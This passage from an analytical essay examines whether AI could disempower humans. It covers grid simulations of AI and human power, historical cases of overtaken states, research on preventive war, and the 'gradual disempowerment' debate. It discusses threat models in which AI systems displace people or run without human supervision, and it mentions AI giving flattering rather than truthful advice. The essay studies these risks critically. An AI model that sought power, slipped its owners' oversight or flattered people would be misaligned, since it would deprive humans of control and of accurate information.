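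The theorem assumes that the players' interests are completely opposed, so it cannot show that the real world is zero-sum. Stavrianos presents this as the extreme case of a more general idea, that unaligned agents will eventually compete for power as they become more capable, and that the competition depends on how similar their goals are. He discusses this idea further in *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*. Turner has since added a caution to his copy of Stavrianos's article. He argues that rewards shape an AI's behaviour during training, but that it is a mistake to think of them as incentives the AI responds to. Results about agents that maximise reward may therefore not describe AI systems trained with rewards.

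In *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems* (2022), Edouard Harris and colleagues simulate a human and an AI whose goals are neither shared nor opposed on a grid of nine squares. The human first learns to pursue its goals while alone on the grid. The AI then learns to pursue its own goals while the human's behavior stays fixed, which represents an AI that learns far faster than people do.

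If the two always have the same goal, they have the same POWER in all 81 combinations of positions. The human has the most when both stand in the centre, where each has the most ways to move, because the AI's options are as useful to the human as the human's own. If their goals are unrelated, the human has the most POWER when it stands in the centre and the AI is stuck in a corner. The human then has less POWER the more options the AI has, even though nobody gave the AI a goal that conflicts with the human's.

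This result depends on Harris and colleagues' assumption that both agents' positions affect each agent's reward. An AI that can move freely is therefore better able to bring about arrangements that it likes and the human may not. If the human cared only about its own position, and the two could share a square, the AI's movements would not affect the human's reward. Unrelated goals lead to conflict only when they concern the same things, or when the agents need the same space or resources. In later work on a larger grid, Harris and colleagues stopped the agents from sharing a square, and this rule alone changed how strongly the agents' POWERs were related.

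The human in Harris and colleagues' simulation cannot adapt to the AI, and neither can the bystander in Yang and colleagues' simulation adapt to the assistant. They cannot retaliate, bargain or withdraw their cooperation, which are the main protections that Fearon, Powell, and Salib and Goldstein discuss. Harris and colleagues say that their model is better suited to the extreme case of a vastly faster AI than to the period before AI reaches that point. These simulations show that one agent's gain can reduce another's power when space is scarce, when their goals concern the same things, or when an assistant's objective leaves someone out. They cannot show how often people will face those conditions, because the researchers chose the grids, the goals and the rules.

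Concentrated power can be dangerous even when agents share a goal. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that when a team of AI agents learns only to do a task well, one agent can gain so much power that its failure or hostility would ruin the outcome for all of them. They argue that training should explicitly limit how concentrated power becomes, much as human teams try to avoid depending on a single person.

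## States and peoples that were overtaken

Societies that fell behind others in power have met at least four kinds of outcome. Some, such as the Aztec and Inca empires, were conquered and lost their independence. Others, such as Qing China, kept their own government but had to accept a stronger state's terms. A few, such as Meiji Japan, caught up. Others, such as Britain, declined peacefully and went on governing themselves.

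### Conquest by a few hundred soldiers

Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook chapter. The Aztec Empire had millions of subjects. Its people drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1520. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* recounts that he returned with native allies and took the city in 1521 after a three-month siege. Smallpox, which had come to Mexico with the Spanish, killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán and badly weakened the Aztec army, according to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*.

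Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire with an even smaller force. In 1532 he ambushed and captured its ruler, Atahualpa, who had about 40,000 soldiers nearby and thought he had little to fear. The Spanish collected an enormous ransom in gold, executed Atahualpa anyway, and took Cuzco in 1533 with help from local peoples. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists explanations that historians combine, including the invaders' audacity, their guns and horses, and divisions within the two empires.

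Neither empire fell because Spain had been outgrowing it. The Aztecs and the Spanish had barely met before 1519, and Cortés's men held a tiny share of the power in Mexico when they arrived. They won by leading a coalition of people who wanted to end Aztec rule. This counts against the growth argument's assumption that a group's control depends on its share of power, because a party with very little power took control of a divided majority. The allies did not gain control either, as Cortés asserted Spanish authority over them after the victory.

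It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without disease. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized the trading ports of Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and no epidemic to help him. But he did not try to rule the large states inland.

### Qing China loses wars and rights

Britain industrialised from the late 18th century, followed by other parts of western Europe and by North America. They became far richer than the rest of the world, which historians call the Great Divergence. Kenneth Pomeranz, whose 2000 book popularised the term, argued that the most advanced part of China had been about as prosperous as England until well into the 18th century. He attributed much of Britain's later lead to easily reached coal and to land and resources in the Americas. Other historians think China fell behind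 earlier.

Britain went to war with China in 1839, after Chinese officials destroyed opium that British merchants had brought in illegally. Britain won easily with its steamships and artillery. Under the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, China gave up Hong Kong, paid an indemnity and opened five ports to British trade. Further agreements took away China's right to set its own tariffs and to try British subjects in its courts. France joined Britain in a second war, which ended in 1860 with their troops in Beijing.

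Japan then overtook China as well. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a collection of historical rivalries compiled at Harvard, describes how China had to give up Taiwan and its influence over Korea after their war of 1894–95. Japan also claimed the Liaodong Peninsula in Manchuria, but Russia, France and Germany made it withdraw the claim, and China had no say in how other powers divided its territory.

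The Qing dynasty stayed on the throne until 1912, and no foreign power ever governed all of China. But China lost control over particular decisions, some for a long time. Britain and the United States kept the right to try their own citizens in China until 1943.

### Meiji Japan copies its rivals

Japan also had to sign unequal treaties in the 1850s, after American warships arrived to demand that it open its ports. It responded much faster. A new government took power in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor and imported Western machinery, advisers and military methods. Military spending rose from 19% of the national budget in 1880 to 31% in 1890. The Belfer Center reports that Japan's national product almost tripled between 1885 and 1899. Much of that increase must have been inflation, since the economist Angus Maddison estimated that real output took from 1870 to 1913 to almost triple.

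After its victory over China, Japan increased its army personnel ninefold in ten years and nearly tripled its navy personnel. It allied with Britain in 1902, attacked the Russian fleet without warning in 1904, and forced Russia out of Manchuria the next year. It had persuaded the Western powers to give up their special courts in Japan in 1899, and it regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

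Japan's recovery shows that a country can close a large gap if it is free to copy the leaders and they are willing to sell it their knowledge. But Japan's recovery did not make Korea safer. The 1895 settlement between China and Japan declared Korea independent, which in practice moved it from China's control to Japan's, and Japan annexed it in 1910.

### Britain makes way for the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the early 1870s and the entire British Empire's by 1916. The US Navy was still much smaller than the Royal Navy, but its tonnage nearly tripled between 1900 and 1910. In 1896, during a dispute over Venezuela's border, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his finance minister that war with America was becoming a real possibility.

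Salisbury understood the case for attacking a rising rival early. He later regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it might have kept the United States small, and said that a nation does not get two such chances. By then the chance had gone, and in 1904 the head of the Royal Navy wrote that Britain could not escape "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" in a war with the United States, so preparing for one was a waste of time.

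Britain instead accepted American demands over territory in Canada and Latin America, fishing rights and the future Panama Canal, and got nothing in return at the time. In the models described earlier, small concessions like these let power shift without a war. The Belfer Center attributes Britain's restraint to more dangerous rivals closer to home, the need to defend its empire, and the lack of another power in the Americas that could serve as an ally against the United States. The policy later benefited Britain, when American loans and then American troops helped it defeat Germany in the First World War.

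Britain lost influence over the rest of the world but kept control of its own laws, taxes and government. Its foreign policy became less free, and in 1956 American financial pressure forced it to abandon an invasion of Egypt. But a Briton who cared mainly about how Britain was run lost very little.

### A smaller share of a larger world

Maddison's estimates of past incomes help separate a country's share of world output from how well its people lived. The figures, in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices, are rough, especially for the 19th century.

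| Country and period | Share of world output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1820–1913 | 33% to 9% | $600 to $550 |
| Japan, 1870–1913 | 2% to 3% | $740 to $1,390 |
| Britain, 1913–1998 | 8% to 3% | $4,900 to $18,700 |

Britain's share of world output fell by more than half, but its people became almost four times as rich. China's share fell by nearly three quarters, and its people became slightly poorer. China's total output hardly changed over the 93 years, so almost all of the fall in its share came from growth elsewhere. A country's share can therefore fall whether its people's welfare improves greatly or not at all. China's output per person later rose, passing $3,000 by 1998.

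Averages like these cannot show the worst losses, because later growth does not help people who have already died. Historians disagree about how many people lived in Mexico before the Spanish arrived, but most think the native population fell by well over half over the next century, mainly because of epidemics. The rise of the United States did Britain little harm and made British investors richer, but it was a disaster for Native Americans because it gave settlers the means and the motive to take their land. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

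### How often does overtaking lead to war?

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the best-known attempt to count such cases. He named the danger the Thucydides Trap, after the ancient Greek historian who blamed a war between Athens and Sparta on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. De Guzman (2026) reported in *‘Thucydides’ Trap’* that China's president, Xi Jinping, asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could avoid the trap.

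Allison's team at the Belfer Center identified 16 cases since the late 15th century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Twelve ended in war. The four exceptions include Britain's decline and the rivalry between Portugal and Spain, which agreed in 1494 to divide the newly discovered lands between them after the pope intervened.

War in 12 of 16 cases is weak evidence that the chance of war is 75%. Even if the cases were a random sample, which they are not, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 90%. *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth* (Hanania, 2021) objects that the key terms are unclear, that the list is biased towards certain cases, and that other causes of war are left out. *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021) makes similar objections and adds that it is unclear how a shift in power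 would cause a war. Hanania notes in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that an appendix to Allison's book discusses the objection that there are too few cases.

Researchers at New York University who re-examined Allison's project found that it never formally defines a "rising" or "ruling" power, and that it relied on a single reference work where historians disagreed. Allison's team lists the First World War, for example, as a case of Germany rising against Britain. But by the team's own account, German leaders wanted to fight in 1914 partly because Russia was rising against Germany, and they expected the Russian army to be three times the size of theirs by 1917. Germany could therefore defensibly be called either a rising or a ruling power.

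The cases also lack a comparison group of pairs whose balance of power was stable. One case, between the Ottoman Empire and the Habsburgs, covers most of two centuries, and European powers fought so often in that period that many such pairs would also have had a war. Wan (2026) argues in *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* that alliances are a more direct cause of wars between leading powers than shifts in power are.

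More fundamentally, Allison counted wars, while the growth argument is about losses of self-rule. France attacked Prussia in 1870 because it feared being overtaken, and its defeat created the unified Germany it had hoped to prevent. Yet France continued to govern itself, as did most of the other great powers on the list that lost their lead. Several of the wars also support Monteiro and Debs's point that rising states sometimes strike first, as Sweden did in 1630 and Japan in 1904.

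### Do states attack because they expect to decline?

The commitment problem implies that a state should be more likely to attack when it expects a rival to become much stronger. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated how common such attacks were among the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997. He counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state that was content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His best estimate is that 29% of the wars, or about 23, fit this description, with a range from 19% to 33%. But his data could not separate preventive wars, which aim to stop a long-term threat, from pre-emptive ones, which aim to forestall an imminent attack. The attackers in these wars also had less than half as much power as the states they attacked, so they do not look much like dominant states striking while they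 are still ahead.

Other researchers have tested whether shifts in power make conflict more likely. Williams, in *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses pairs of states from 1816 to 2010 that were neighbours or included a major power. Each state's power is an index based on its population, industry and armed forces. For two states A and B, the size of a shift is 1 − k, where

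k = (A's power this year × B's power next year) / (A's power next year × B's power this year)

or the inverse of this if it is above 1. If A and B each start with 10% of the world's capabilities, and a year later A has 9% and B has 11%, k is about 0.82 and the shift is 0.18. Shifts that large are unusual, since half of all the shifts are below about 0.05. Williams finds that larger shifts in the coming year go with a higher chance of a militarised dispute in the current one. The link is statistically significant, but he considers it negligible in practice.

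This test has two weaknesses. A leader who fears decline may be thinking about the next 20 years, not just the next one. A dispute can also change the balance of power a year later, so part of the link may come from disputes causing power shifts. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tests the theory more directly by estimating how strong each state could have been expected to become. It finds that a state with a better expected chance of winning a future war is more likely to be attacked. However, Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, finds that the preventive motive was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

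Poor measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Carroll and Kenkel's *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) found that the standard ratio of two states' capabilities predicts who prevails in a dispute barely better than random guessing. If researchers can hardly measure the balance of power, they will have trouble detecting the effects of a change in it.

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds a stronger effect by taking into account how unequal the two states already are. He argues that a power shift is most dangerous when a dominant state faces a weak one that is about to rise, because attacking a weak state does the attacker little damage and the result is fairly certain. War between near equals is more destructive and riskier, so a declining state will tolerate a larger shift before attacking. He tested this on states whose rivals were trying to build nuclear weapons. In an earlier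 version with 113 cases, moving from the rough balance between Egypt and Iraq to the huge advantage of the United States over Iraq raised the estimated chance of a preventive attack by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%. If he is right, Allison's focus on the moment when two powers draw level is misplaced, because the declining side has most reason to attack long before that, while its rival still looks weak.

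Historical data cannot show what would have happened if a rising state had been able to bind itself. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested this by having students at a Chinese university play a bargaining game for money. In each of two stages, a rising player offered a declining player part of ten tokens. The declining player could accept or fight, and a fight cost each of them five tokens and gave the winner all 20. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 80% in the first stage to 30% in the second, as in the earlier example of the two pies. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, one more than the rising player could offer in that stage.

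| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Early fights |
|---|---|---|
| Declining player starts with an 80% chance of winning | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance | Peace | 41.0% |
| 80% chance, but the rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |

The differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but much smaller. Many players kept the peace against their interests, and many others fought when they could have had a better deal, partly because rising players who could make binding offers often offered too little. Declining players had good reason to distrust promises that were not binding. In the first two versions in the table, rising players could promise anything for the second stage, but they then gave away less than one token on average. When Abbink and colleagues raised the cost of fighting from five tokens to nine, early fights almost disappeared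 as long as the first offer was generous.

This evidence suggests that expected decline contributes to war, but usually only modestly. The size of the effect depends on how large the shift in power is, how unequal the two sides are and how damaging a war would be.

### Why the next case might be different

Famous conquests are a biased sample. Cortés and Pizarro are remembered because they overthrew empires with a few hundred men each, while expeditions that failed or went home get much less attention. Peaceful declines are also easy to overlook because they lack dramatic events. We can't use the number of famous conquests or Allison's list to estimate how often a group that falls behind loses its self-rule.

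Attitudes to conquest have changed as well. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to take territory by force, and Lindley estimates that at least 70% of the wars he studied would be illegal by present standards. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. According to the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, President Truman called such wars "weapons of dictators" while the Soviet Union was building its first nuclear weapons. But the same article counts the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war, so the norm is not absolute. It is hard to tell how much of the peace between great powers since 1945 is due to norms and how much to nuclear weapons, which make fighting far more destructive.

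Every rival in these cases was human. The conquerors needed food, could fall ill and could not copy themselves, and they usually wanted something from the people they defeated. Britain fought China in order to trade with it, and Spanish rulers in Mexico and Peru lived on the labour and tribute of their native subjects. The United States, by contrast, had little use for Native Americans' labour and mostly wanted their land. In the 1830s it forced tens of thousands of them to move west. An AI system that needed land and energy but no human workers would have the same motive to displace people, and unlike the settlers, it would not depend on a world in which humans can live.

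## Losing influence without a fight: when institutions stop needing people

Governments and companies depend on citizens, workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is a large part of why institutions serve people at all. If AI removes this dependence, humans could lose control of the future even if no AI system seeks power and each one follows its instructions.

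The argument consists of six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
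4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, such as making addictive videos, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. People who lost influence over all of them could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme case might not be able to feed themselves.

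Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. This corresponds to the step in the growth argument where humans' share of power shrinks, and it can happen even if power is not zero-sum. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. That requires competition over something scarce.

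The economy is the clearest example of this dependence. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60% of the country's income. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because customers have earned money by doing other useful work. If AI did all this work, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

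In the past, cultural ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear with those people. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, gave the example of the Cathars in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation. He described them as a Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems could write, spread and read ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could outlast its human believers.

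Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that waits for a person to approve every decision will lose customers to one that doesn't, even if everyone involved would prefer to keep people in charge. Duvenaud thinks employing a human surgeon could come to look as irresponsible as letting a child operate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that the process may begin well before AI works alone, since people will probably first compete against teams of people and AI.

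*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* criticizes the first claim, questioning whether institutions are well enough aligned with people today to correct their own mistakes. Duvenaud himself thinks that citizens' control over their governments is already weak. If so, people have less influence to lose, but they also rely more on being needed.

### A government that no longer needs its workers

Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. A 30% tax on all income raises 30, including 18 from wages. AI then triples the country's income to 300, but wages fall to 15. The same tax now raises 90, of which only 4.5 comes from wages.

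The government has three times as much to spend and could make everyone better off, but voters have lost leverage. Before the change, a general strike would have cost the government the 18 it raised from taxes on labor and most of the 12 it raised from taxes on capital, because factories would have stopped too. Afterwards, a strike would cost it 4.5, or 5% of revenue. A single AI company that earned a third of the capital income could cost the government 28.5 by moving abroad. A government that wanted to protect its revenue would give more attention to that company than to schools.

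Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would only move the problem, because people who had lost their economic influence would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Duvenaud expects many citizens to become full-time activists, since lobbying for larger payments would be their only way to get ahead. A government under this constant pressure might restrict their political rights to protect itself.

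Citizens could still vote, but they would have fewer ways to respond if a government ignored the result. Today soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that abuses the population they come from risks a coup. Kulveit and colleagues think automated security forces could remove this check on governments and suppress protests before they grew.

How much a state would depend on AI companies is very uncertain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models Britain after widespread automation. The option for taxing automation that brings in the most revenue raises about 5.2% of output, whereas British taxes now raise more than a third. In the basic version of the model, the profit that AI's owners can extract settles near an eighth of output. It rises to about a quarter if their pricing power grows as automation spreads, and to nearly half if AI also captures a growing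 share of the economy.

thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues but doubts that taxes matter so much. Many Americans pay no federal income tax and can still vote. He thinks ordinary people's leverage comes mainly from their ability to rebel or to refuse to work. This is a reasonable correction, but it makes little difference to the prediction, because AI could weaken that leverage too.

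### Decisions that people make too badly or too slowly

Under AI Impacts' argument from inferiority, described earlier, people might also hand over control because AI may make better decisions than they do. AI Impacts notes that people might also choose AI because it is cheaper or faster, even for decisions they would make better themselves. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison with an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell an honest candidate from one who is merely good at interviews.

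The objection that people do not lose power by owning superior software is most convincing when the owner can judge the results and switch to another product. Cotra's heir cannot confidently do either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. People routinely delegate decisions but can still change the goals and rules or take back authority. Delegation permanently disempowers them only if they lose every realistic way to do so.

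AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* concerns the time people need to notice a problem, think about it and respond. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who takes a second and a half to react covers about 42 metres before touching the brake. Similarly, if a parliament takes two years to pass a law, and AI makes an industry change ten times as fast as it does now, the industry will have gone through the equivalent of 20 years of present-day change by the time the law passes.

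AI Impacts lists several replies: AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have, nobody knows how much civilisation's survival has depended on deliberate steering, and AI will also speed up detecting and responding to dangers. The last reply is a better argument that people could stay safe than that they would stay in control, because AI systems would be doing the steering. But safety and control may not be very different if the systems are aligned. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI.

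### Why governments extended the vote

Kulveit and colleagues claim that states became more responsive because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. They cite historical research for this claim but do not test it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a related explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They use a mathematical model and the history of several European countries to argue that elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution.

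In their model, the rich extend the vote because they cannot credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth. Suppose the poor can threaten revolt in only one year out of ten, perhaps after a bad harvest. The rich can offer them money that year, but will have no reason to keep paying in the other nine. The vote is a better offer because it lets the poor influence taxes in quiet years too. This is a version of the commitment problem in which the poor are the side about to become weaker.

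Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) tested the theory on Britain's Reform Act of 1832. They counted the Swing riots, a wave of rural unrest between the elections of 1830 and 1831, within 10 km of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. But the farm labourers who had rioted, often by smashing threshing machines, did not benefit directly. The act mostly gave the vote to middle-class men, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884.

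Adam Przeworski's worldwide study *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) found that poorer men tended to gain the vote when there was a threat of unrest, while women more often gained it because political parties expected to win their support. So the threat of revolt only partly explains why voting rights spread.

Mass warfare gave governments another reason to satisfy ordinary people. A 1918 law expanded Britain's electorate from about 8 million to 21 million, after millions of men without the vote had served in the First World War or worked for the war effort. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2012) studied how inheritance taxes in 19 countries changed between 1816 and 2000 when a country extended the vote or mobilised a mass army. They found that these taxes became much heavier after mass mobilisation, but found little evidence that extending the vote had the same effect. This supports the view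 that votes achieve more when a government also needs the voters.

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. The Soviet Union depended on millions of workers and soldiers and still starved or killed millions of its people. The historical evidence supports the claim that being needed has helped people win rights, especially when they could organise and threaten to withdraw their support. It doesn't establish the stronger claim that Kulveit and colleagues need, that people who already have rights lose them when they are no longer needed.

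### Governments that live on oil

Oil states, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing example of governments that can pay their bills without taxing workers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and several other differences. He found some evidence that such governments use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

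Countries with oil may differ from countries without it in other ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over time, in some cases from as early as 1800. They asked whether a country became less democratic as its income from oil and minerals rose. They found no general tendency for this to happen, and in some tests resource wealth went with more democracy.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Producer governments began to receive it themselves when they nationalised their oil industries. If this explanation is right, the harm depends on whether the money reaches the government without passing through its citizens, as AI revenue might. But a dividing date chosen after seeing the results is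 less convincing than one predicted in advance.

Ross concluded in a 2015 review that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is different from turning democracies into dictatorships. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives Norway as a counterexample to the usual pattern because it invests its oil revenue in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. The evidence from oil is therefore more worrying for people whose countries are undemocratic when AI revenue arrives.

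People can be prosperous without having political power. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly prosperous by world standards but have little say in government, a position that resembles relative disempowerment. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Being needed gives workers little leverage if their employer can easily replace them. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than nine tenths of the workforce, but they cannot vote and have fewer rights than citizens, who do much less of the work.

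### Landowners and pensioners

Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), compares humans who live off AI capital to the landed aristocracies of Europe. Just before industrialisation, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. Millidge gives three reasons why their ownership of the old economy did not secure them the same position in the new one.

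First, capital shifted from farmland to factories and railways, which earned more and could expand much faster. Second, landowners could not buy a share of all the growth, because much of it came from new firms that needed little outside money. Third, investors could not capture all the gains from businesses they did not understand. If a landowner lends money to a factory at 5% interest and the factory earns 20% on it, the manufacturer keeps the other 15% and can soon do without the loan.

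The history of Britain's aristocracy partly supports this. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the country's land. Cheap American grain then pushed down rents, and in 1911 the House of Lords, which hereditary landowners had long dominated, lost its power to block most laws. Aristocratic families lost control of the country but kept comfortable lives. Commenters on Millidge's essay point out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, and the writer Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England.

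Other landowners lost both, because ownership protected them only while the state was willing to enforce it. After the Second World War, the Soviet authorities in eastern Germany took large estates without compensation. Japan's government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell most of the land they rented out, and inflation soon made the payments almost worthless.

Pensioners seem to be the best evidence that people can keep their influence without working. They can usually vote, and many own property. In the 2020 American election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that the growth of Social Security, the American public pension, helped turn older people into one of the country's most politically active groups. They mobilised when politicians threatened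 to cut it.

It is unclear whether votes explain why governments pay pensions. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2004) compared the policies of 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies did not spend noticeably more on public pensions than non-democracies with similar incomes and numbers of old people. Governments may pay because today's workers expect to grow old, or because most workers have parents they would otherwise have to support. Pensioners are protected by people the economy still needs, and full automation would leave no such group. Even now the protection can fail. In 1996 the Russian government was short of revenue and left millions of pensioners unpaid for months, although they could vote.

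### Does owning AI keep people in control?

The most direct objection to the gradual disempowerment argument is that AI does not earn money for itself. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that human wages could disappear but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have their AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, people could make more of them so cheaply that competition would push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If their pay stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to humans.

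A commenter replies that companies face competition too, yet some make profits, reinvest them and gain lasting advantages. thezvi questions whether humans will remain in charge of AI. He expects many owners to let AI systems run themselves because those who insist on supervising theirs will fall behind.

In an online discussion of *gradual disempowerment*, one of Millidge's commenters compares AI's owners to shareholders, who profit from companies they barely understand. This works well today, but shareholders rely on auditors, courts and rival managers to keep companies honest. If AI did all of these jobs, owners would have nobody else to check it. Their protection would then come mainly from alignment, as another commenter implies. This commenter argues that aristocrats would probably have kept their position if their share of the capital had come with an equal share of industrialists and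 workers entirely devoted to enriching them.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, gives Davidson a different reply, that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it more than before. Davidson asks why, since people already rely on it to protect their wages and savings. A commenter answers that a worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner who loses a pension might starve. Kulveit also notes that legal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how the government spends it.

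However, the decline of British kings may have been more like a takeover than a gradual drift. Another commenter points out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after conflicts with Parliament, and that later monarchs gave way with these examples in mind.

Claassen (2021) argues in *Property and Political Power* that property gives its owner political power only if the owner is free to invest it. By that test, someone who lives on a monthly payment from the state has an income but almost no political power, while someone with a large block of voting shares has both. Most people now own little they could invest.

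This supports Davidson's main conclusion that the likely result is extreme concentration of power among a few humans. He sees no good reason why the heads of the leading states and AI companies would also lose control if their AI were aligned. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If a few humans kept control, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's terms, but everyone else would still lose power.

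Kulveit doubts that even those few people would be in charge. He thinks the head of a large state or corporation often serves it more than they control it, and that AI systems working for an institution would serve the institution's interests. Davidson asks why its leaders would not notice this and change the AI's goals. Neither explains in detail how it would happen, and this is the least developed part of the argument.

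### Can people pass laws in time?

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of corporation for AI agents. It responds to the worry that such companies would disempower people by arguing that governments could tax their assets and humans could still vote and regulate AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) considers this hope delusional because democracies already fail to control private economic power. That goes too far, since democracies have broken up monopolies and taxed the rich heavily. But Scheve and Stasavage's findings suggest that they taxed the rich most heavily when governments needed mass armies, and automation could remove the leverage people have when governments need them.

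Mohseni's condition for human safety also applies to laws, which would keep constraining AI only if the penalties they could impose on it stayed large compared with what it could produce. Davidson suggests a way to make people less dependent on repeated political decisions. A government could give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have assets rather than an allowance, although a later government could still confiscate those assets.

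Davidson's other hope is that truthful AI would warn people before they lost control. Duvenaud calls such help the biggest reason for optimism but doubts it would be enough. People may see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the world wars, and governments may not let citizens use AI that helps them organise against the government. Davidson himself describes a case where AI companies stop offering truthful advice because customers prefer flattery.

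In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit adds that companies and states would have AI advisers too, and probably better ones. For illustration, he supposes that individuals now account for 60% of the world's agency, and companies and states for 20% each. If personal AI doubled what individuals could do, while companies and states became ten times as capable, individuals' share would fall to 23%. Institutions could also design their AI systems to work together, while millions of personal assistants would serve people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would still need a state that tries to empower them.

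Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for treating technology as the main force and people as bystanders. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, political movements and social conflict. People may react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it. Gradual disempowerment could therefore stall, reverse or turn into open conflict. The Swing riots partly support him, because they helped to change who could vote, but farmers still needed the rioters' labour and the government feared their numbers.

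Davidson would leave most of the work until the problems begin to appear, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. *Position* instead argues for passing taxes on AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Waiting would give people better advice but, if automation continued in the meantime, less power to act on it.

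## What deployed AI systems show so far

The time people have to pass such laws depends partly on how many decisions they have already handed over to AI. Most of the detailed evidence on this comes from figures AI companies publish about their own staff and customers.

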